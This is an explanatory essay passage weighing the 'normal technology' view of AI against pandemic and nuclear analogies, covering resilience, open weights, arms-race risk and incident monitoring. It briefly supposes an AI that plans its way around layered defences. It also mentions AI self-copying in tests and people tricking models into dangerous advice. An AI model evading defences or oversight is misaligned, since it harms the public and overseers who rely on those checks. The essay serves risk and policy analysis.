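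"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for slow adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work first. Surveys from August 2024 found a similar gap with AI: about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

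Slow adoption does not protect anyone from terrorists or criminals, who can use AI without having to redesign an organisation. For those risks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, and to tighten controls on dangerous biological materials. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because such a policy depends on a single barrier that one leaked model or cheaper training method could defeat.

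Critics dispute different parts of this view. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to speed up AI research until they far surpass people, and the precedents would then no longer apply. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal at all. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts that the labour market has so far looked normal, but thinks that abilities which surprise even the developers justify extraordinary government restrictions. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct.

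The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In Asterisk, both say AI will be a normal technology until systems can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best people. Both also agree that the result will not be normal if such systems arrive within a decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the "normal technology" framework unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves.

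Much of the case for resilience holds even if the forecast is wrong, because early warning systems and better-protected hospitals would be useful either way. Open-weight models are the main difficulty. Releasing them could help defenders and keep a few companies from gaining too much power, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to work together. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months can therefore be valuable if someone uses the time to prepare.

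### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons, the other comparison in the 2023 statement, are no better a model for AI than pathogens are. Both AI and nuclear weapons could do irreversible harm worldwide, as Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, but the physical obstacles are very different.

| | Pathogen | Nuclear weapon | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle to making more | None once it is spreading | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Computing power for training, but very little for copying a released model |
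| Can inspectors count it? | Roughly, by testing people | Mostly | Hardly |
| Does it copy itself? | Yes | No | In some tests |
| Peaceful use | None | Power stations | Often the same model |

Treaties on nuclear weapons work partly because inspectors can track materials and count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI is much harder to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two rival states could therefore each believe they were ahead and expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues also fear that governments might delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. One system in that role could do more harm than any number of copies elsewhere.

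For accidents with civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that neglects the safety of its power stations suffers most of the damage itself. That argument doesn't apply to military AI, which they leave out of their analysis, or to a model that someone can use against people in other countries.

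### What carries over from pandemics

The most useful lesson from pandemics is about exponential growth. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" extended the curve of rising cases, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project uses this example to argue that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

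One correct warning doesn't show that every alarming curve will continue, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But when a hazard really is multiplying, it is better to act early. If cases double every 2.1 days, as they do for hazards A and B, intervening a week earlier means dealing with about a tenth as many. The same would be true of an AI worm that doubled at that rate. A faulty update that reaches 1,000 hospitals at once, however, would have to be caught before its release.

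Surveillance carries over too. Health agencies look for infections, while an agency monitoring AI would also need reports of incidents, new abilities and changes in how people use the systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that companies may not report every incident. It cites two incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light only after the Hugging Face break-in.

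The AI counterpart of a silent epidemic might be a company whose models improve very rapidly in secret, which the joint essay in Asterisk calls potentially catastrophic. Both camps want independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, so that outsiders would have a chance of noticing.

Layered defences help against both viruses and AI, but an AI that can plan might study the layers in advance and find a way round several of them. Defences against AI therefore need to differ from one another more than defences against a virus do. For example, a person who tricks a model into giving dangerous advice still has to get an order past a DNA supplier, and the same trick is unlikely to work on the supplier.
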